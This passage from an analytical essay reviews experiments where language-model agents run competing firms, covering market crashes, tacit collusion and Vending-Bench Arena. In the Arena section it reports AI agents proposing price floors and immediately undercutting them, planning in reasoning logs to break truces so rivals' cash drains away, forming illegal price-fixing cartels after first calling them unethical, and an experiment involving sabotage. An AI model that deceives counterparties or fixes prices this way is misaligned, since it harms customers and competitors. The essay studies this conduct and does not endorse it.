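
The second explanation depends on which prices the firms can see, and descriptions of the setup differ on this. The sample prompt that Karten and colleagues publish gives the average market price but no individual rival's price. According to Swarms's documentation for the open-source version, each firm sees a small random sample of competitors' prices. If firms saw only the average, they would get the same kind of price information at every discovery limit, and the second explanation couldn't account for the extra failures. If the discovery limit also sets the size of each firm's sample, then raising it shows more prices to both consumers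 and firms, and nobody can tell which change caused the extra failures.

The experiment has no separate setting for what firms see, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations. Testing two more combinations would distinguish them. In one, consumers would compare five firms while each firm saw only one rival's price. In the other, consumers would see one price while firms saw all of them. If the second explanation is right, firms in that last market should still cut their prices, even though they would gain no customers by doing so.

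Firms might not cut prices more if they could see more of their rivals' prices. A firm that knows a rival's exact price can undercut it by a cent, but it can also notice a rival's cut quickly and respond, and the threat of that response may keep everyone's prices up. The rules of Agent Bazaar support the part of the explanation about customers, but nothing in the experiment directly supports the part about firms.

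### How strong is the evidence?

Without stabilising firms and at a discovery limit of 3, each model ran only three markets, with fifteen firms in total. It is safer to treat these as three observations than as fifteen, because firms in the same market don't fail independently. A firm that takes its rivals' customers pushes several of them towards bankruptcy at once, and each closure then sends customers to the firms that remain.

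By that count, all three of Gemini's markets crashed, two or three of GPT's did, and none of Sonnet's did. If Gemini and Sonnet were equally prone to crashes and three of their six markets crashed, all three would be Gemini's by chance one time in 20, and all three would belong to the same model, either Gemini or Sonnet, one time in 10. The evidence that the two models differ is therefore not very strong, although three runs of each couldn't have produced a clearer difference.

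It is particularly easy to read too much into the zero for Sonnet. If Sonnet's markets crashed 60 per cent of the time, about one set of three runs in 16 would still contain no crash. Someone who treated the 15 firms as independent would conclude, with much more confidence, that each firm's failure rate was unlikely to be above about 18 per cent. The gap between Gemini and GPT is even weaker evidence of a real difference. Even if all 30 of their firms failed or survived independently, two identical models would differ by three or more failures out of 15 about 39 per cent of the time.

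The evidence against Gemini is stronger, because Karten and colleagues report that its bankruptcy rate also stayed above 80 per cent when some, but not all, of the five firms had instructions to hold their price. In three runs of five firms, a rate above 80 per cent means that at least 13 of the 15 firms failed, so every market lost most of its sellers. The researchers used the same three seeds each time, so these runs add less evidence than runs with new seeds would, but they still make it unlikely that three unlucky runs explain the whole result.

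The cash tax affects the timing more than the outcome. Without it, a firm that sells nothing would still fail within the simulated year, after 250 days. But most such firms would survive an untaxed run of 100 days, the default length in the study's list of settings. A study that stopped then could describe the market as healthy even though several firms had no customers and were certain to close.

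### What the simulation leaves out

Karten and colleagues note that their simulation lacks order books, differentiated goods and correlated demand, which are features of real markets. They conjecture that the complexity of real markets would probably make the failures worse, but not all three features are likely to have that effect.

Differentiated goods would probably make a crash less likely. If some buyers prefer one firm's product, that firm keeps them when a rival charges a cent less, and their purchases can cover its overhead. All the firms in The Crash sell the same good, which is the hardest case for sellers.

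Consumers in the simulation arrive independently, so a bad day is usually only slightly bad. In a real market, many buyers may stay away together, during a recession or after a product scare, which is more dangerous because every firm's cash shrinks at once. The simulation also has no order book, the list of standing offers to buy and sell on an exchange. Most shops have no close equivalent, but order books matter a great deal in financial markets, which is a reason not to apply these results to share trading.

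### Has anyone repeated it?

As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of The Crash or results from the same experiment with newer models. The evidence that LLM firms ruin one another in this market comes from one research group, although the group also tested models besides these three.

The open-source version from Swarms lets a user change the model with a single setting, but its documentation includes no results from running it. The default run lasts only 15 days, which is too short to reproduce the crash, so a user who sees five healthy firms at the end learns almost nothing about the published result. A firm that starts with $500 and pays no tax would have to lose more than $33 a day to go bankrupt in that time, but its overhead is only $2 a day. The documentation says that instability tends to appear late and suggests a longer run.

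*Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) presents a separate benchmark with a similar name, Bazaar. In it, an LLM merchant chooses a product's features and price in repeated sealed-bid auctions, where sellers can't see one another's offers before they bid. Customers' preferences are hidden and shift without warning partway through, and rival merchants have different cost advantages. Bazaar scores the merchant on its profit and how well it adapts, so it can't show whether a whole market of such merchants would fail.

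## Why do other experiments find high prices instead of a crash?

Other research groups have also made LLM firms compete, and most of those firms overcharged their customers instead of ruining themselves. Karten and colleagues call their own firms' behavior the "opposite pathology", although their Claude Sonnet 4.6 firms also kept prices well above cost.

The experiments differ in what the firms sell, what they can see, how the researchers worded the instructions, and whether a firm can run out of money. Researchers have tested some of these differences by changing one and keeping the rest fixed. The evidence about the others is much weaker because it comes only from comparing separate studies.

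### Two firms with a reason not to undercut

In the winter of 2023–24, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two firms, both run by OpenAI's GPT-4, set prices against each other for 300 rounds (*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, 2024). GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the exact prices are mostly of historical interest, but much of the later research has reused the design.

Each firm sells its own version of a product at a unit cost of $1. Buyers differ in which version they prefer, and some buy nothing if both are expensive. When the firms charge *p*₁ and *p*₂, the first one's sales in a round are

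*q*₁ = 100 × *e*^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) / (*e*^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) + *e*^((2 − *p*₂)/0.25) + 1)

The 1 at the end stands for the option of buying nothing. At $1.80 each, both firms sell about 41 items and make a profit of $32.70. If one cuts its price to $1.70, it sells 51 and makes $35.50, while its rival still sells 34 and makes $27.20. A ten-cent cut raises profit by only 9 per cent, whereas it doubled the water stall's profit. The undercut firm also keeps most of its customers. The competitive price is $1.47. The monopoly price, which would give the two firms the largest total profit, is $1.92.

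Before each round, the model received its firm's sales and profits and both firms' prices for up to 100 past rounds, along with notes it had written for itself the round before. The firms could communicate only through their prices. Fish and colleagues didn't tell the model the demand formula or that the rival was also a program.

They compared two prompts, both of which made long-run profit the top priority. One repeated the point, adding that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The other encouraged riskier experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". They ran each prompt in 21 markets.

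Prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts. With the undercutting prompt, they averaged $1.69 over the last 50 rounds, about halfway to the monopoly price. With the profit prompt, they were substantially higher, sometimes above $1.92, and the firms' total profit came close to the maximum. The line about undercutting lowered prices even though it only reminded the model of something it already knew. When Fish and colleagues asked firms with the profit prompt whether a lower price usually sells more, they said yes all 20 times.

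In February 2026, the researchers repeated the profit-prompt markets with GPT-5.2, which newer models have since replaced. Prices averaged $1.79, and the median was $1.72. Prices also stayed high when demand changed randomly, when products differed in quality, and when each firm had a different prompt. In the market with different prompts, the firm with the undercutting prompt charged less and earned more.

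### Does fear of a price war hold prices up?

Fish and colleagues looked in the firms' notes for a reason for the high prices. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences about plans mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. About 60 per cent of the 221 came from firms with the profit prompt.

A model's stated reasons may have little to do with the price it chooses, so the researchers tested the connection. They rewound all 42 markets to early rounds, replaced a firm's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had the model choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials, prices averaged 3.9 cents higher than in the original runs. Sentences recommending undercutting lowered them by 3.8 cents. The method also deleted the firm's other notes, which might have changed prices by itself, but it did so in both sets of trials, and prices rose in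 one and fell in the other.

Fear of a price war therefore raises prices, though not by much. Among firms with the undercutting prompt, it added 5.8 cents, about a quarter of the 22 cents those firms charged above the competitive price late in their runs.

The firms also reacted mildly to each other. Fish and colleagues estimated these reactions from rounds 101 to 300. With the profit prompt, a firm charged about 1 cent less after its rival had charged 10 cents less, and it carried about half of its own last price change into the next round. If the rival's cut lasted, the estimates imply that the firm's price would settle about 2 cents lower with the profit prompt and about 0.3 cents lower with the undercutting prompt. With responses this small, price changes die out quickly instead of growing.

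Fish and colleagues interpret the pattern as reward and punishment, in which firms match higher prices and retaliate against lower ones. A punishment of 2 cents for a 10-cent cut wouldn't deter a firm that had done the calculation, but a firm that simply expected a price war might still avoid cutting its price. The estimate also comes from markets where both firms were selling plenty, so it can't be used to predict what a firm does after losing its customers.

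Fish and colleagues also tried making the firms care less about future profit, which in theory should make undercutting more attractive. They changed the undercutting prompt to state that profit now is better than profit later. The average price barely changed, from $1.689 to $1.685 in 12 runs, and a firm's plans were 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars.

### The same high prices with identical goods

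In The Crash, a firm could lose all its customers over a one-cent difference. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied LLM firms under similar pressure. In its main market, two firms sell identical goods at a unit cost of 10 cents. Customers buy 1,000 items a round, all from the cheaper firm or half from each if the prices match, and won't pay more than 36 cents. If both firms charge 36 cents, each makes a profit of $130 a round. If one then cut its price by 1.3 cents, it could take the whole market and make $247.

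The 1.3 cents is the gap between neighbouring prices on the list of 21 that most of the programs in the study had to choose from. On that list, the competitive prices are 10, 11.3 and 12.6 cents. If all the firms charge 12.6 cents, each makes $13, and a firm that undercuts the others by one step still makes $13. If they all charge one step more, a firm can increase its profit by undercutting.

Conventional learning programs mostly reached competitive prices. Bichler and colleagues tested seven of them in every possible pairing, including each program against a copy of itself, for ten million rounds per pairing. Of the 21 pairings that did not include the program UCB, 20 reached competitive prices. UCB kept prices near the ceiling when it faced a copy of itself.

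Bichler and colleagues ran their LLM firms on Gemini 3 Flash, the model whose firms did worst in The Crash. They connected the model to the market in two main ways.

- A raw-history firm sees each of the last 100 rounds, including its rival's prices, and posts one price every round.
- A summary firm sees, for each price it has tried, its average sales and profit at that price, but nothing about its rival's prices. Every 25 rounds it gives a probability for each of the 21 prices, and a program draws its price from those probabilities until the next update.

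Each item sold creates 26 cents of value, the gap between the 10-cent cost and the 36 cents a buyer would pay. When two raw-history firms competed, buyers kept 15 per cent of that value and paid about 32 cents, nearly the highest possible price. That is 0.85 on a price index that runs from 0 at unit cost to 1 at the ceiling. When two summary firms competed, using the same model with a different interface, buyers kept 95 per cent and paid about 11.3 cents, a competitive price with an index of 0.05.

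The two kinds of firm differ in several ways, so Bichler and colleagues changed them one or two at a time in a version of the market that Fish and colleagues had used. They measured prices on an index that is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price left the index near 1. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved it, and so did replacing the raw history with a summary. Doing both lowered it further. Making all the changes, with updates every 50 rounds, lowered it to 0.13. Each version ran only five times and the runs varied widely, so the order of these effects is more reliable than their size.

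In another of these tests, shortening the raw history didn't lower prices. This is some evidence against short memory as the cause of the price war in The Crash, whose firms see only three days of their own accounts.

The firms' notes changed with the interface too. Among raw-history firms, 94 per cent of notes discussed the rival, for example how to avoid a price war or return to a high price after a low one. Only 34 per cent of summary firms' notes did, while nearly all of them discussed which prices had sold and which hadn't. A firm that can't see its rival has little reason to interpret a lost sale as a rival's competitive move, and may conclude that its own price was too high.

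### A simple rule that drifts downward

Bichler and colleagues wrote a short search rule that imitates the summary firms. It keeps a score for each of the 21 prices, based on the profit that price has recently earned. After each round, the score of the price just charged becomes

new score = *λ* × latest profit + (1 − *λ*) × old score

where *λ* sets how quickly the rule forgets. The rule then takes the price the firm has recently charged most often and subtracts a penalty from every higher price, in proportion to how many steps higher it is. Lower prices carry no penalty.

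Suppose the penalty is 0.1 for each step up. A price two steps up that scores 0.5 drops to 0.3, while a price two steps down that scores 0.4 stays at 0.4. The rule ranks the lower price first even though the higher one has earned more. It then turns the scores into probabilities, leaves some chance of trying a price a few steps up, and blends the result with the firm's recent prices so that its choices change slowly.

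When a rival undercuts a firm that follows this rule, the firm's usual price earns nothing and the score for that price falls. Lower prices that sold keep their scores, so the firm moves down, and the penalty then applies from the lower price. Bichler and colleagues also included a separate penalty for prices that sold nothing, but it was close to zero when they fitted the rule to the data, and caution about raising prices was enough to produce the drift.

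They tested the rule by replacing the LLM firm with it in 70 games that they hadn't used to fit it. Its average error in the final price was 0.020, compared with 0.033 to 0.074 for the alternatives. They added the blending step only after an earlier version undercut too often, in 81 per cent of late rounds compared with the LLM firm's 59 per cent. The rule therefore describes how summary firms behave but doesn't establish how the model makes its choices, and it doesn't fit raw-history firms at all.

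Bichler and colleagues also set the lowest allowed price at unit cost. No firm in their identical-goods market could sell at a loss, which ruled out the kind of price war Karten and colleagues describe.

### A high price with a cheaper rival beneath it

Real competitors are unlikely to use the same interface. Bichler and colleagues paired a raw-history firm with a summary firm that updated every round and could see its rival's price. In the last 100 rounds, the raw-history firm always charged the 36-cent ceiling. The summary firm matched that price in two rounds out of three and went one step below it in the third, and so earned 66 per cent of the profit.

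When Bichler and colleagues hid the rival's price from the summary firm, the market never settled. The raw-history firm repeatedly went back to the ceiling, and the summary firm followed at a lower price. The raw-history firm then briefly undercut the summary firm to win customers before going back up. The average price was 26 cents, and the summary firm earned 71 per cent of the profit. The researchers call this pattern anchor-and-harvest, because one firm's high price lets the other profit by staying just under it.

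These were single runs, as were the markets with more firms. In the market with three raw-history firms, the price repeatedly fell and recovered. With four, it stayed at the 36-cent ceiling from round 74 on. With one raw-history firm and two summary firms, it ended near the competitive price. One run of each is too few to separate the effect of an extra firm from chance.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), a study with many more runs, found a similar division of profits. Lee put four firms in a market like that of Fish and colleagues, with a competitive price of $1.33 and a monopoly price of $2.05. The firms used the cheapest models from four companies: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Reasoning was turned off or at its lowest setting. Each firm saw its own short notes and all four firms' prices for the last 20 rounds. Lee tested eleven combinations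 of models, with 20 runs of 200 rounds for each.

| Firms in the market | Average price | Profit index | Runs that settled, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | $1.91 | 0.79 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | $2.29 | 0.72 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | $1.51 | 0.24 | 14 |
| Four GPT | $2.62 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | $2.08 | 0.92 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | $1.82 | 0.73 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | $1.56 | 0.33 | 16 |
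| One of each | $1.41 | 0.02 | 5 |

The figures cover the last 50 rounds. The profit index is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the monopoly profit. The GPT markets score below 0 because in most runs their prices drifted so high that buyers left. In 14 of the 20 runs, prices reached $2.80 to $3.20.

Opening prices explain much of the difference. In every run, all Gemini firms opened at $3.00 and all Claude firms at $2.50. Prices fell for about 30 rounds and then mostly stopped falling, so markets that started higher tended to stay higher. Four Gemini markets never left $3.00. Each firm in them earned less than half the competitive profit, and the firms described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

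After round 30, the Gemini firms responded to only 22 per cent of new undercuts by cutting their own price, and the Claude firms to only 18 per cent. High prices lasted in these markets because firms had largely stopped reacting to undercutting, and they showed little sign of punishing it. This also made it safe to undercut them. In the markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek firms, the DeepSeek firms charged $1.79 and earned more than the Gemini firms, which charged $1.85.

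Lee's results also seem to count against the idea that fear of a price war keeps prices up. The DeepSeek firms mentioned price wars in 53 per cent of their notes and the Claude firms in 4 per cent, yet Claude's markets had higher prices. However, these figures cover all the markets each model took part in, and a firm may mention a price war because it is already in one. The experiment by Fish and colleagues is still better evidence that this fear keeps prices up, although it covers only GPT-4.

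Mixing models didn't clearly lower profits overall. The average index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model ones, a difference that could easily be chance. After correction for seven comparisons, none of the seven mixed markets differed clearly from its single-model counterparts on Lee's main test, so the differences between particular mixtures are only suggestive. GPT-5 nano had a much clearer effect on stability. Prices settled in 11 of the 100 runs that included it and in 102 of the 120 that didn't.

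### Models that price below cost

Some LLM firms in experiments other than The Crash did sell at a loss. In seven of Lee's 220 runs, the average price ended below 95 cents, even though each unit cost $1. All seven runs included GPT-5 nano firms.

*Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) compares nine model families in one pricing game and finds both high prices and prices below cost. With two firms in the market, Claude Sonnet 4.5 priced above the competitive level in more than 98 per cent of rounds, and its median score was above the monopoly level. The open models mostly ended below the competitive level. Llama 3.1 8B, a small, now old model, priced below cost through most of its runs when the prompt stressed competition.

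The competitive prompt had a more limited effect on GPT-5, lowering the highest prices but leaving the usual price level largely unchanged. On an index where 1 is roughly the monopoly level, the quarter of rounds with the highest prices started at 1.02 with the ordinary prompt and at 0.48 with the competitive one. Changing the model can therefore move a market from monopoly prices to steady losses within the same game, while changing the prompt has had smaller effects in the cases reported so far.

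### The experiments side by side

| | Karten and colleagues | Fish and colleagues | Bichler and colleagues | Lee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goods | Identical | Differentiated | Identical in the main market, differentiated in the interface tests | Differentiated |
| Firms | 5 | 2 | 2, with single runs of 3 and 4 | 4 |
| Overhead and bankruptcy | Both | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Competitive price, as a multiple of unit cost | 1.00 | 1.47 | 1.00 to 1.26 with identical goods | 1.33 |
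| What firms see | Own accounts for 3 days and some information on rivals' prices | 100 rounds, the rival's price and own notes | 100 rounds with the rival's price, or a summary without it, and own notes | 20 rounds, all prices and own notes |
| Prompt | No instruction to hold prices in the baseline | Long-run profit, plus a line on profitability or on undercutting | Profit-focused for raw-history firms, neutral for summary firms that update every 25 rounds | Long-run profit |
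| Length | 365 days | 300 rounds | 300 or 2,000 rounds | 200 rounds |
| Models | Gemini 3 Flash, GPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4, later GPT-5.2 | Mainly Gemini 3 Flash | Four low-cost models |
| Outcome | Most firms failed with two models and none with the third, when buyers compared three prices | Prices above competitive with both prompts | About 3.2 times unit cost with raw histories, 1.1 times with summaries | High prices with Claude and Gemini, lower with DeepSeek, unstable with GPT |

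The two columns for Gemini 3 Flash show opposite results. In both studies, its firms sold identical goods and the model posted one price at a time using a record of recent rounds. So neither the model nor identical goods can be enough to cause a crash, although Sonnet's firms survived under the same rules, which suggests that the model matters.

The number of firms could explain part of the difference, since five firms have more chances to start a price war than two. But prices stayed high in most of Lee's four-firm Claude and Gemini markets, and in Bichler and colleagues' single run with four raw-history firms. None of the studies that found high prices tested five firms.

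A stronger possible explanation is the difference in what firms can see. The sample prompt from The Crash gives a firm only the market's average price, which is close to hiding prices, a change that halved the index in Bichler and colleagues' tests. In Lee's markets, every firm sees every price, and firms whose prices had settled usually charged the same price to the cent. Firms that see only an average would find it harder to match each other that exactly, and in The Crash a small mismatch can leave a firm with no customers. A firm with no customers can't ignore an undercut the way Lee's Gemini firms did. Those firms still had customers at $1.85 when their rivals charged $1.79.

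Hidden prices could therefore help start a price war, but they don't obviously explain prices below cost. In Bichler and colleagues' tests of the interface, the average price stayed above the competitive price even with every change in place.

### What overhead and bankruptcy could explain

Only the firms in The Crash must pay overhead even when they sell nothing and can go out of business. Part of the effect is arithmetic. Five firms with equal shares in The Crash need a price 33 per cent above unit cost to cover their overhead. Suppose the firms in the other studies charged the same prices as before but had overhead of the same relative size, a third of unit cost for each item they sell at the competitive price.

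In the market of Fish and colleagues, firms would make money even at the competitive price, which is 47 per cent above cost. Buyers there prefer some products to others, so competition stops pushing prices down while firms can still pay the rent. In Lee's market, firms would almost exactly break even at the competitive price.

With identical goods, that protection disappears. Under the same assumption, each firm in Bichler and colleagues' market would owe about $16.70 a round. Raw-history firms earn around $110 and could easily pay it, but summary firms earn about $6.50 and would all fail once their savings ran out. The study has no overhead or cash limits, so its summary firms stay in business and buyers benefit from their low prices.

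High prices wouldn't protect every firm either. Bichler and colleagues ran one market on GPT-5.6 Terra in which the average price was 34 cents and one firm took 96 per cent of the profit in the last 100 rounds. The other firm earned about $9 a round, too little to pay $16.70. In Lee's markets, firms in the four Gemini runs stuck at $3.00 would lose money because so few people buy at that price, and firms in most of the GPT markets would fail for the same reason. Firms in The Crash can't fail this way, because its buyers never refuse a price.

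These calculations assume that firms would charge the same prices if they could go bankrupt, and nobody has checked that. A model that reads a smaller cash balance every morning may cut its price to win customers quickly, or it may avoid a price war it can't afford. Firms in the other experiments also hold no stock, so they have no unsold goods to clear below cost.

Direct comparisons show that the prompt, the interface and the choice of model can each change prices. The evidence for the mix of models is weaker. None of these four studies has run the same market with and without overhead or bankruptcy. The simplest way to test their effect would be to repeat The Crash with Gemini 3 Flash, no overhead or cash tax, and unlimited credit. If prices still fell below unit cost, the way firms compete for customers would be causing the price war, and overhead would mainly affect how many firms go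 bankrupt. If prices stayed up, the threat of bankruptcy would be part of the cause of the original price war.

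## Do price agreements between AI sellers hold?

The firms in those experiments could communicate only through their prices. Sellers that can write to one another can avoid a price war more easily by agreeing on a price. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which AI models run competing vending machines, the models make such agreements, but some undercut the agreed price as soon as their rivals accept it.

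### How the contest works

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI systems, also has a single-seller version of the simulation. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a description of that version, the model manages stock, orders, prices, supplier negotiations, daily fees and disruptions for a simulated year. Some suppliers are adversarial, so a firm's unit cost depends partly on how well it bargains. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, says a run starts with $500 in cash and lasts 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Only the final bank balance counts towards the score.

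Arena puts several models at the same location, where they can email one another, trade goods and send money. Each model knows that its rivals are AI systems, but not which model runs which machine, because they all use human names. *Andon Labs*, a third-party page of notes about the company, quotes the instructions from a round with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to these instructions, only the most profitable agents will continue after a year, and the others "will be shut down".

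In Agent Bazaar, a firm that wants prices to rise has to go first and lose sales until the others follow. Firms that can email each other can all raise their prices at the same time. But a firm can also promise a rise that it doesn't intend to make, and leave its rivals to raise their prices alone. It can offer a rival cheap stock in return for a higher price, or complain to the location's management, though complaining achieves nothing. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that management sent the same automatic reply every time, saying the report "may or may not be acted upon".

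### The July 2026 round

In July 2026, Andon Labs ran Arena with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. TechRepublic reported six runs.

| Model | Final balance | Agreements broken, all runs | Agreements broken per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About $7,400 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | About $7,000 | 11 | 1.8 |
| Kimi K3 | About $3,200 | 1 | 0.2 |

The balances come from TechFeed and the counts from TechRepublic. The last column assumes that the counts cover the same six runs. Dagens, a news site, gives the same counts but doesn't independently confirm them, because both it and TechRepublic draw on TechCrunch's report of the experiment.

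The counts don't show what share of its agreements each model broke, because they don't include how many it entered. The 11 agreements that Opus 5 broke could be nearly all of the 12 it joined or a small share of 60. Kimi broke only one, but it may have rarely agreed to anything.

Breaking agreements also didn't clearly help the sellers. Opus 5 broke by far the most and came second, behind Sol, which broke two. Sol came first despite paying $655 in customer refunds, compared with $8.54 from Opus 5 across the six runs.

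Dagens and TechRepublic both report a record average balance of $11,182 as the result of this competition. But TechFeed gives $11,181.87 as Opus 5's average over five runs of the single-seller test, and Epoch AI also describes that test's score as a five-run average. An Arena average of $11,182 would also be hard to reconcile with a second-place finish at about $7,000. The record is therefore not evidence that broken truces are profitable.

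### One price war, step by step

In the clearest example, all three firms were paying $1.50 a bottle for drinks when Sol proposed that none of them sell below $2.15. It promised that they would all sell out at a profit within a couple of days. The other two agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14, according to the TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) relays.

Dagens reports that Opus 5 first cut its price to match, then offered its rivals new truces. Its reasoning logs show that it planned to break these truces immediately to drain the rivals' cash.

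To see what each step could be worth, suppose that 30 people a day each buy a drink from the cheapest machine, splitting evenly if the prices match. The figures below are calculated from those assumptions, not taken from Arena results, and exclude the daily fees.

| Step | Sol's price | Each rival's price | Sol's daily profit | Each rival's daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All keep the agreement | $2.15 | $2.15 | $6.50 | $6.50 |
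| Sol undercuts | $2.14 | $2.15 | $19.20 | $0.00 |
| Both rivals match | $2.14 | $2.14 | $6.40 | $6.40 |
| The price war continues to $1.60 | $1.60 | $1.60 | $1.00 | $1.00 |

Sol cuts its price by a cent a bottle and triples its sales, which earns it an extra $12.70 a day until its rivals respond. If they only match its price, each of the three firms then makes 10 cents a day less than under the agreement. Sol would need 127 days at that price to lose what it gained in one day, so matching a small cut hardly deters anyone from making one.

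A deeper price war is a much stronger deterrent. At $1.60, each firm makes $5.50 a day less than it would at $2.15, and three days of this would more than cancel Sol's gain. Firms that care about their own profit can keep an agreement if each expects its rivals to respond this strongly.

Suppose the price has fallen to $1.60 and Opus 5 proposes going back to $2.15. If every firm does so, each makes $5.50 more a day. If the others go back to $2.15 but Opus 5 charges $2.14, it makes $19.20 a day and they sell nothing. A rival that had just bought 50 bottles for the recovery would have $75 tied up in unsold drinks. It would be worse off than during the price war, when it was still making $1 a day.

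Opus 5 also offered rivals discounted stock if they charged the retail prices it wanted. This could help an agreement hold, because a rival that undercut would lose its discount. The effect is small if the rival has other suppliers. A 10-cent discount on ten bottles a day is worth $1 a day, so a rival would have to go without it for about two weeks to lose what it gained from one day of undercutting. The threat is much greater if the rival has nowhere else to buy. *Andon Labs* describes an early version of Mythos Preview turning a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer.

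### Why a contest for first place weakens agreements

Each model's goal in July was to make more money than the others, according to TechRepublic. A firm with that goal has less reason to keep a price agreement than one trying to make as much money as possible.

In the example, Sol gets $19.20 ahead of each rival by charging $2.14 for a day. In a price war at equal prices, all three firms then lose the same amount, so Sol keeps its lead however long the war lasts, unless Sol runs out of money. The prospect of a price war would therefore deter a firm interested in its own profit, but not one that only wants to finish first.

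A price agreement that everybody keeps is worth nothing to a firm that cares only about its rank, because its rivals gain as much as it does. Such a firm would join only if it expected to gain more than its rivals, perhaps by being the first to cheat.

The fixed end date also weakens price agreements. A firm that undercuts on the last day faces no later punishment, and rivals who expect this have less reason to keep their promises the day before. The same reasoning can apply to each earlier day of the year. The end date probably doesn't explain Sol's cut to $2.14, though, since Dagens places that cut early in the test.

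Real shops can usually stay open after coming second, so Arena probably makes price agreements look more fragile than they would be between firms whose owners just want a good profit.

### What happened to prices and cash

Neither Dagens nor TechRepublic gives daily prices or mentions a bankruptcy. If each firm started with the usual $500, even Kimi's final balance of $3,200 was more than six times as much. But if the final balances are averages over the six runs, a firm could have failed in one of them. For example, Kimi would average $3,200 if it ended one run with nothing and the other five with $3,840 each.

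Together, the three firms ended about $16,100 above their starting cash. Opus 5 gained roughly $6,500 of that, 39 per cent less than its average gain when it was the only seller. Some of the difference may come from sharing customers, not lower prices, so the full difference can't be treated as the cost of the price wars.

These firms did far better than the Gemini and GPT firms in The Crash, but the ability to talk may not be the reason, because Arena also had three sellers instead of five, different models and different rules about costs.

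Broken agreements could make prices more volatile without ruining any firm. If the firms in the example spend half their days at $2.15 and half at $1.60 as they repeatedly make and break agreements, the standard deviation of the market price is about 28 cents. Email speeds up these swings, since firms can agree to raise every price overnight, and a firm that breaks the agreement can bring prices down the next day.

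Sellers broke fourteen agreements in six simulated years, or about one every five months in each market. That is too few to keep prices swinging constantly, unless each break set off a long series of further price cuts. Sol's first cut lowered its own price by less than half a per cent.

### Earlier rounds with other models

Agreements had raised prices in an earlier round. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 recruited all three rivals into a price cartel, according to Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The price of bottled water rose to $3, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, and the model wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!" The firms in that round also fought price wars. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 still took part in cartels, though less than earlier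 Claude models had.

*Testet KI-agenters «samarbeidsevner»* (Knudsen, 2026) reported in August that an experiment with several AI agents, in which Anthropic tested a model of its own, had also led to both price coordination and sabotage.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives more detail on five Arena runs in which Claude Fable 5 competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did, so any agreement covered at most two of the three sellers. If those two both charge $2.15 in the example above, the third can charge $2.14 and take every customer without breaking a promise. Fable 5 finished behind both others.

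At least one of Fable 5's schemes was a response to a price war. In its reasoning during that run, Fable 5 described itself and a rival as squeezed by "penny wars" and treated an agreement as a way to improve their margins. Undercutting can therefore lead to a cartel as well as follow from one.

Earlier in the same run, Fable 5 had ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Opus 5 behaved similarly in July. According to TechRepublic, it noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later proposed price floors. So a model's refusal at the start of a long run is weak evidence of what it will do months later.

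Five runs are too few to measure how often a model forms cartels, so Andon Labs ran 24 more in other business simulations. Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in nine of its 12 runs, and Opus 4.8 in four of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in ten, so the results suggest, but don't establish, that Fable 5 forms them more often.

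Fable 5 also sent its rivals about six times as many emails as Opus 4.8 did. Andon Labs found that, after adjusting for this, Fable 5's rate of coordination emails was still more than double Opus 4.8's. If that rate is a share of all emails, Fable 5 sent at least 12 times as many emails about coordination. Some of the difference in cartels could come from how often each model proposes one, even if both are equally willing to join when asked.

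## Do language models amplify crashes in financial markets?

Some language models amplify crashes in simulated markets, but others don't. In one simulation, LLM traders turned a 2.6 per cent dip into a crash by selling because the price was falling. In another, LLM traders that knew roughly what an asset was worth kept its price close to that value.

Financial traders decide how much to buy or sell, and their combined orders move the price, whereas the firms in the earlier experiments posted prices themselves.

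### How selling moves the price

Suppose that every 1,000 shares sold lowers a share's price by 10 cents. One trader sells 5,000 shares, and the price drops by 50 cents. Others see the drop and sell 2,500 shares, which lowers the price by another 25 cents and leads to the sale of 1,250 more. If the pattern continues, the price falls by $1 in total, twice the first drop. In general, if each drop leads to another *m* times as large, and *m* is less than 1, the total is the first drop divided by 1 − *m*. If *m* is 1 or more, the drops don't shrink, and the price keeps falling until the sellers run out of shares or somebody starts buying. The number *m* plays the same role here as *a* × *b* does for the fly book.

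Traders who buy because a share is cheap instead push its price back towards its value. Suppose the share is worth $100 and its price is $90. If their buying closes 30 per cent of the gap each round, the gap shrinks from $10 to $7, then to $4.90 and $3.43. But they can also buy too much. If their combined buying raises the price by $25, which is 2.5 times the gap, the price ends up $15 too high. Selling in the same proportion would then leave it $22.50 too low.

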